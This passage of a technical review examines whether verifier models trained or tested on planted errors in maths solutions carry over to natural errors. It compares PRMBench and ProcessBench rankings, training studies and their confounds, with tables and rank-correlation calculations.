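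No solver chose these moves, so the errors are not natural. They are closer to planted errors, because each is an alternative to the next step of a correct solution, but nobody designed them to look tempting. The grades measure progress as well as validity, so an inefficient move gets a lower grade than an efficient one, even though a roundabout step in a proof isn't wrong.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on different data with the same method. PRMBench is built from PRM800K, so they didn't use it to test verifiers trained on PRM800K.

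| Training data | ProcessBench (natural errors) | PRMBench (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 18.4 | 61.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 54.0 |
| Math-Shepherd and planning | 44.0 | 61.0 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 | – |
| PRM800K and planning | 62.9 | – |

The planning data alone was a poor substitute for natural solutions. The verifier trained on it scored 91.3 on new planning problems and 84.0 on a kind of puzzle not in its training data, but only 18.4 on ProcessBench. But on the planted errors in PRMBench, it outscored the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's natural solutions.

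Adding planning data to natural solutions helped, especially with Math-Shepherd. On Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd verifier had been far too lenient, accepting 96.7% of the correct solutions but locating only 4.0% of the errors. With planning data added, it accepted 79.7% and located 13.6%. Becoming stricter in this way raises F1 for a verifier that accepts nearly everything.

The gain for PRM800K was smaller and limited to easier problems. F1 rose from 70.4 to 77.3 on GSM8K and from 66.9 to 70.1 on MATH, stayed about the same on OlympiadBench, and fell from 53.2 to 51.6 on Omni-MATH. With Llama-3.1-8B, F1 also rose on GSM8K and MATH but fell on both sets of olympiad problems.

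The mixed training sets were also twice as large, because the researchers added as much planning data as there was natural data. Without a verifier trained on twice as many natural solutions, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the planning data. Pisano and Navigli looked through 100 examples and thought that the planning data had made verifiers better at detecting when a solver sets up the problem wrongly, for instance by adding a restriction that isn't there. Step-local corruption seldom produces such mistakes, so this improvement would be valuable, but they give no count.

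### Equal amounts of planted and natural errors

The closest thing to a direct contest comes from Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to criticize solutions, locate the first error and write a correction, using critiques that the same model had written. The critiques came from one pool of problems and solutions, but the team produced them in three ways:

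- The model criticized a natural solution without help.
- The model criticized a natural solution after reading a correct one.
- The model planted an error in a correct solution and then criticized and corrected the result.

They trained on between 10,000 and 170,000 critiques of each kind. Correction accuracy below is the share of solutions for which the trained critic ended with the right answer, across eight sets of mathematics and science problems. The F1 covers PRM800K and ProcessBench and also requires a sound correction, so it is lower than ordinary ProcessBench scores.

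| Training critiques | Correction accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Natural errors, no help | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Natural errors, correct solution shown | 58.3% | 45.1 |
| Planted errors | 49.0% | Unstable |

Training on planted errors made the critic worse at correcting solutions, and its accuracy fell as the amount of data grew. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the planted errors, which were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables.

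The 9-point gap between planted errors and the best natural critiques overstates the effect of where the errors came from, because the model could consult a correct solution when it wrote those critiques. In the fairer comparison, with natural critiques written without a correct solution, critics trained on planted errors still did 6 points worse, even though the model had, if anything, an advantage with planted errors because it knew what it had changed.

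But the task may also have put planted errors at a disadvantage because each training example includes a correction. To correct a planted error, the model only has to restore the step it changed, while correcting a natural attempt may require a new approach. A critic trained on easy repairs could get worse at correcting solutions without getting worse at finding errors. The F1 scores are too unstable to show whether this happened.

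It mattered much less which model had made the natural errors, at least for a critic meant to check the work of many models. When the team took 10,000 training examples from just one of seven solvers, correction accuracy was between 55.9% and 56.5%, compared with 56.8% for a mixture of all seven. The solvers included models with 1.5 billion parameters and much larger ones.

These planted errors were also crude. The result is evidence against asking a model to insert a bug with little guidance, but not against more careful methods such as TROJAN.

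Other researchers mix the two sources. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) trains a verifier for problems with diagrams on about 553,000 wrong solutions from its own solver, labeled by rollouts, and about 302,000 solutions with planted misreadings. To plant a misreading, Gemini 1.5 Flash describes the diagram, swaps a condition in a correct solution for a similar one, and continues from there. Choosing among 32 solutions per problem, the verifier picked a right answer for 55.0% of problems in one collection, compared with 50.7% for taking the most common answer. This result supports the mixture but doesn't show what each source contributed. The gains that Juneja and colleagues report don't isolate the effect of the source either, because their generator also makes its errors harder as the verifier improves.

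### What else could explain weak transfer

The source of the errors is only one possible reason why a verifier trained on planted errors might do badly on natural solutions. The main comparisons control for different factors.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Differs besides the source |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and Wang, before and after training | Base model | There is no verifier trained on natural errors |
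| Pisano and Navigli, planning only or PRM800K | Base model, training method, approximate amount of data | Subject, style of writing, way of labeling |
| Li, Luo and Du, planted errors or Math-Shepherd, one PRM each | Base model, type of problem, amount of data | Way of labeling |
| Tang and colleagues, planted or natural errors without help | Base model, pool of problems, amount of data | What the model knew when it wrote the critique |

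The change of subject between training and testing probably explains much of the weak results in the logic and planning studies. The planning verifier lost only 7 points when tested on an unfamiliar puzzle but more than 70 when tested on mathematics. By contrast, Li, Luo and Du found that FG-PRM scored only about one percentage point lower on MATH when it was trained on errors planted in grade-school problems rather than in MATH problems.

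The base model also matters a great deal. Pisano and Navigli trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PRM800K with the same method, and they scored 60.6 and 46.9 on ProcessBench. Chi and Wang's Llama verifier scored 19.2, which is more fairly compared with something like 46.9 than with the best Qwen verifier's score. Most of the remaining gap could come from the subject and amount of training data, since the PRM800K verifiers were trained on about 350,000 samples of mathematics and Chi and Wang's on 20,000 of logic. Chi and Wang's score nearly doubled between 5,000 and 20,000 examples, so it might well have kept rising with more data.

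Label noise can have the opposite effect, making natural errors look like worse training data than they are. Labels for planted errors are usually more reliable than those from the rollouts that Zhang and colleagues tested. If a verifier trained on planted errors matches or beats Math-Shepherd, the better labels may be making up for worse errors.

The decision threshold, the score below which a PRM's step counts as wrong, is easier to overlook. Suppose a verifier trained on planted slips gives correct steps 0.9, planted slips 0.1 and natural errors 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 catches every planted slip but no natural errors, while a threshold of 0.7 catches both and still accepts every correct step. Missing the natural errors at 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the verifier can't tell right steps from wrong ones.

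For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues choose the threshold that gives each PRM its highest F1 on the GSM8K part and use it for all four parts. This somewhat adjusts a verifier trained on planted errors to natural ones, but only to those in easy problems. Pisano and Navigli's planning verifier accepted 9.3% of the correct GSM8K solutions, while their Math-Shepherd verifier accepted 96.9%. Verifiers that differ so much in strictness are hard to compare at a single threshold. AUROC, which Kamoi and colleagues used for their verifiers, avoids this problem because it covers every threshold.

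None of these comparisons fully isolates the source of the errors. Doing so would mean starting with natural flawed solutions, taking correct solutions to the same problems, and planting errors of the same types at similar points. The same people or software would label both sets, and one base model would train on equal amounts of each. Write S(P, N) for the score of a verifier trained on planted errors and tested on natural ones, and S(N, N) for one trained and tested on natural errors. The cost of using planted errors would be

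S(N, N) − S(P, N)

The more familiar comparison, S(P, P) − S(P, N), combines this loss with any difference in difficulty between the two tests. FG-PRM's small drop from 0.499 to 0.484 comes from this kind of comparison.

Matching where planted and natural errors occur may be the hardest part. Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing where to plant errors, and their models got no better at correcting mistakes. Formal logic would be an easy place to start. Kamoi and colleagues already use software to label natural errors in formal logic, and Chi and Wang use software to check planted ones. Training one model on each kind of error would therefore remove the difference in subject matter and most of the label noise.

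## Whether tests built from planted errors rank verifiers correctly

Planted errors that make poor training data for a verifier may still make a good test. During training, a verifier can learn any shortcut that separates planted errors from correct steps. It doesn't learn from a test, which only has to rank the better verifier higher. *SAFE* (2026) trains a verifier for questions that combine several facts. Adding hard cases from real use to its planted training errors raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The paper suggests that planted errors cover the types of mistake broadly but miss some of the more complex failures. Missing those failures is less of a problem in a test than in training data.

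If a test built from planted errors inflates every verifier's score by about the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when verifiers are good at catching different kinds of errors. Suppose verifier A catches 95% of slips and 30% of misreadings, while B catches 80% of slips and 60% of misreadings. On a planted test with 90% slips and 10% misreadings, A catches 88.5% of the errors and B catches 78%. If a solver's own mistakes are 30% slips and 70% misreadings, B catches 66% of them and A only 49.5%.

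### PRMBench

Several teams have scored their verifiers on both ProcessBench, where experts located natural errors, and PRMBench, where the errors are planted. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular kind of error. This produced 6,051 cases in eight categories of nearly equal size. A ninth category contains 165 alternative correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, to test whether verifiers accept unfamiliar methods. The 6,216 cases average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first error comes on average at step 7.8.

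Five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent checked 10% of the cases. They judged whether a solver might plausibly have written the altered solution and whether it was wrong in the intended way. More than 92% of the checked cases passed. If the unchecked cases are similar, up to about 500 of the 6,216 could be faulty.

PRMBench's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for recognizing wrong ones. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. The table shows average scores for 14 open PRMs, four commercial models acting as critics, and three volunteers who took a 450-case version.

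| Planted error | PRMs | Commercial critics | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition or premise | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Rule that holds only in another setting | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction of another step | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Contradiction of an established fact | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
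| False claim made with great confidence | 64.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| None (alternative correct solution) | 95.3 | 99.3 | 96.2 |

The same three categories were hardest for PRMs and commercial critics. PRMs did worst on redundant steps and critics on missing premises. The critics' result fits what Kong and colleagues found in natural proofs, where unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments accounted for more than half of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted.

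The low scores for redundancy are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a redundant step doesn't affect correctness, and they treat circular reasoning as a form of redundancy. Together these two categories make up about a quarter of the test. A verifier that accepts a true but unnecessary step loses points on PRMBench without making a mathematical mistake.

One PRMBench example shows how artificial a planted solution can be. The problem asks for a product of four terms, and the solution correctly reduces it to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. GPT-4o then added an unnecessary detour through the formula for a sum of sines. PRMBench labels eight steps as wrong, but only two contain a false equation. Three others state a true identity or apply it correctly. The solution still reaches 1/8 and ends with "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x." A solver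 trying to get the problem right would be unlikely to write that, and a verifier could infer from it that something had gone wrong earlier. Song and colleagues call the case representative, but they don't report how often such giveaways occur.

### Nine models on both tests

ProcessBench and PRMBench use different scales, so only the order of the verifiers can be compared across them. A verifier that accepts every step scores 0 on ProcessBench but about 46 on PRMBench. PRMBench averages the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for wrong steps. Because 2.1 of every 13.4 steps are wrong, this verifier gets about 0.915 on the first and 0 on the second. By the same formula, a coin flip would score about 43, although Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50.

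Nine models have scores in both original papers. Their ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Type | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic | 68.8 (1) | 87.9 (1) |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 66.8 (2) | 61.9 (3) |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.1 (3) | 42.1 (5) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 63.6 (4) | 71.5 (2) |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | PRM | 61.1 (5) | 36.4 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Critic | 57.4 (6) | 45.5 (4) |
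| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | PRM | 54.4 (7) | 28.4 (8) |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | PRM | 54.2 (8) | 26.6 (9) |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRM | 47.0 (9) | 31.5 (7) |

Nine models form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. The two tests agree on the better model in 30 pairs and disagree in 6. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is therefore

τ = (30 − 6) / 36 ≈ 0.67

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Fewer than 1% of random orders would agree as well as the PRMBench and ProcessBench rankings do, so PRMBench scores are informative about how verifiers handle natural errors. But PRMBench can badly misrank a particular pair. Skywork-PRM-7B leads QwQ by 1.5 points on PRMBench and trails it by 29.4 on ProcessBench. Among the pairs that the two benchmarks rank in opposite orders, the largest PRMBench lead was 7.7 points.

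Counting redundancy as an error doesn't explain these reversals. The nine models keep the same order, apart from a tie between the two RLHFlow models, when they are scored only on PRMBench's four "soundness" categories: contradictions of facts, contradictions of other steps, rules used where they don't apply, and overconfident claims.

The difficulty of the problems explains more. PRMBench's problems come from MATH, while half of the ProcessBench average comes from olympiad problems. Comparing PRMBench with each part of ProcessBench separately gives:

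| Part of ProcessBench | Pairs in the same order as on PRMBench |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32 of 36 |
| MATH | 32 of 36 |
| OlympiadBench | 27 of 36 |
| Omni-MATH | 27 of 36 |

Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 falls from 53.6 on MATH to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while QwQ's falls less, from 78.7 to 61.3. A test of natural errors in school-competition problems would also have overrated Skywork on olympiad problems. Nine models are too few to measure this effect precisely, but some of the disagreement is clearly not caused by planting.

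The two teams also ran the models differently. Zheng and colleagues asked critics only for the first wrong step. They took the most common of eight answers from open models such as QwQ but a single answer from GPT-4o, and this difference may have helped QwQ overtake GPT-4o. Song and colleagues showed critics two worked examples and had them judge every step. The examples mattered little, since GPT-4o scored 68.1 without them and 66.8 with them. Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 cases to save money.

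PRMBench may favor PRMs because its errors come late, whereas many of the errors in ProcessBench are in the first few steps. Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd detected later errors more easily, while commercial critics did about equally well at every position. In three of the six reversed pairs, a PRM beat a critic on PRMBench and lost to it on ProcessBench, and no pair changed in the opposite direction.

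The threshold can matter more than any of this. One table in the PRMBench paper gives Skywork-PRM-7B a score of 36.2 instead of 65.1, which would drop it from third place to last, and *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* reprints the lower figure. At 36.2, the verifier accepted 30.1% of correct steps and caught 79.7% of wrong ones. At 65.1, it accepted 88.5% and caught 42.7%. The difference looks like a change of threshold, although the PRMBench paper doesn't explain it.

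Scores may also reflect overlap with training data, which is why Pisano and Navigli left verifiers trained on PRM800K out of their PRMBench results. Skywork hasn't disclosed how it trained its PRMs, so overlap could have raised their scores. But known overlap didn't help the Qwen2.5-Math-7B verifier trained on PRM800K much. Zhang and colleagues' GPRM paper reports that it scored 58.3 on PRMBench, below Skywork-PRM-1.5B, and 56.5 on ProcessBench, about 20 points above that model.

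### Verifiers from 2026

Three papers from 2026 give both scores for verifiers that their authors trained. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compares four verifiers trained from the same 4-billion-parameter base model, each with a different kind of machine label for natural solutions. The first learned from ordinary rollout labels. The second learned from PAV, which adds a bonus when a step raises a second model's chance of success. The third learned from the paper's own method, CPMI, which needs no rollouts and scores a step by how much it raises a model's probability for the right answer compared with wrong ones. The fourth used rollouts for the first step and CPMI for the rest.

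The table also includes four verifiers that Pisano and Navigli trained on planning puzzles, and three versions of GPRM, which learned first from planted errors and then from hard PRM800K examples.

| Verifier | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels, 4B | 38.8 | 27.7 |
| PAV, 4B | 49.6 | 36.6 |
| Math-Shepherd data, 7B | 54.0 | 30.4 |
| CPMI, 4B | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| CPMI and rollouts, 4B | 60.7 | 36.8 |
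| Math-Shepherd and planning data, 7B | 61.0 | 44.0 |
| Planning data only, 7B | 61.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with planning data | 67.5 | 73.6 |
| GPRM-4B, first stage | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| GPRM-4B | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.6 | 75.8 |

These 11 verifiers form 55 pairs. The tests rank 46 pairs in the same order and 9 in the opposite order, so τ = (46 − 9) / 55 ≈ 0.67, the same as before.

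That figure overstates how useful PRMBench is for close decisions. The last four verifiers in the table beat the other seven on both tests, which accounts for 28 of the agreements. The tests disagree on 9 of the remaining 27 pairs, where the choice is less obvious.

Six of the nine disagreements involve the verifier trained only on planning puzzles. It ranks above all six verifiers listed before it on PRMBench and below all six on ProcessBench. On PRMBench it leads the verifier trained on rollout labels by 22.6 points, so even a wide lead can be misleading when a verifier was trained on unusual data. When this verifier is excluded, the two tests agree on 42 of 45 pairs. GPRM was trained on planted errors and ranks near the top on both tests, so such training doesn't always cause this problem.

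The comparison between PAV and CPMI is better controlled because Lee and colleagues used the same base model and solutions for both and chose the best threshold separately for each test. CPMI scores 9.2 points higher than PAV on PRMBench and 2.0 points lower on ProcessBench. But another table in their paper lists a ProcessBench score of 39.5 instead of 34.6 for what appears to be the same CPMI verifier, which would put it ahead on both tests.

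The verifiers that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained from a single base model also ranked in a different order on each benchmark. The one trained on Lean labels led on PRMBench, and the one trained on human labels from PRM800K led on ProcessBench. Overlap between PRM800K and PRMBench can't explain this reversal, because it should have helped the PRM800K verifier on PRMBench, where that verifier scored lower.

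### Finding a weakness and predicting performance

The strongest argument for a planted test is that it can show which kinds of mistakes a verifier misses. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask their experts to classify errors, so a developer can't tell from a ProcessBench score whether a verifier has trouble with false facts or missing premises. PRMBench scores each type of error separately. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for example, scored 78.5 on false claims made with confidence but 57.6 on missing premises, and it flagged only 3.5% of redundant steps.

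Such a result is useful even if the test has an unrealistic mix of errors. A verifier that accepts most planted omissions has a weakness worth investigating, even if solvers rarely leave things out. Trojan-Bench exposed graders that gave credit for the right theorems in the right order without checking the argument. Planting also makes it easy to look for the same weakness in other subjects. Song and colleagues used their method to build another 5,504 cases in physics, chemistry and biology, and redundancy and circular reasoning were again the hardest group of errors for PRMs.

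A developer who wants to know which verifier will work best on real solutions can't rely on PRMBench's overall score, because it gives eight kinds of error nearly equal weight and nothing suggests that solvers make them equally often. PathFinder-PRM-7B, the verifier from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench by 67.7 to 65.5 but loses on ProcessBench by 69.5 to 73.5. Most of its PRMBench lead comes from circular reasoning, where it scores 65.8 to Qwen's 55.1. Its average lead on the six kinds of error other than redundancy and circular reasoning is only about 0.7 points. Reweighting the category scores could correct the mix of errors, but it couldn't correct for any difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors.

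An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how a planted test could lead a developer to a bad design choice. GPRM normally reads the whole solution before judging a step. The researchers removed parts of this design, one or two at a time, from the first-stage version of GPRM-4B:

| Removed | Loss on PRMBench | Loss on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| Check that the step serves the problem's goal | 3.0 | 7.6 |
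| Verdicts on earlier steps | 3.1 | 11.2 |
| Check of the step's own logic and calculation | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Later steps and earlier verdicts | 6.7 | 15.3 |

Of the parts that can be removed from GPRM, the later steps matter least to its performance on PRMBench but most to its performance on ProcessBench.

The scoring rules probably explain some of the difference. A false alarm early in a solution fails the whole case on ProcessBench but affects only one of about 13 steps on PRMBench. That should make most losses larger on ProcessBench, and four of the five are 2 to 4 times as large there. The fifth, from removing later steps, is 12 times as large, so the scoring rules could explain it only if they affected this loss far more than the others. Scoring PRMBench by the first error would show how much of the difference remains.

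Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose the best of eight solutions to MATH and OlympiadBench problems and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the PRMs' success and their PRMBench scores. The correlation was 0.28 in a fuller comparison with 13 PRMs and four sets of problems. Math-Shepherd did slightly better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at choosing solutions (74.3% to 73.4%), despite scoring 18.5 points lower on PRMBench.

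Six of the seven PRMs also have ProcessBench scores, which gives 15 pairs. In 8 of them, the PRM with the higher PRMBench score was also better at choosing solutions. ProcessBench scores also matched in 8 pairs, about what guessing would get. On this task, ProcessBench's natural errors were therefore no better a guide than PRMBench's planted ones, though the seven PRMs' results differ by only 2.4 points, so much of their order may be due to chance.
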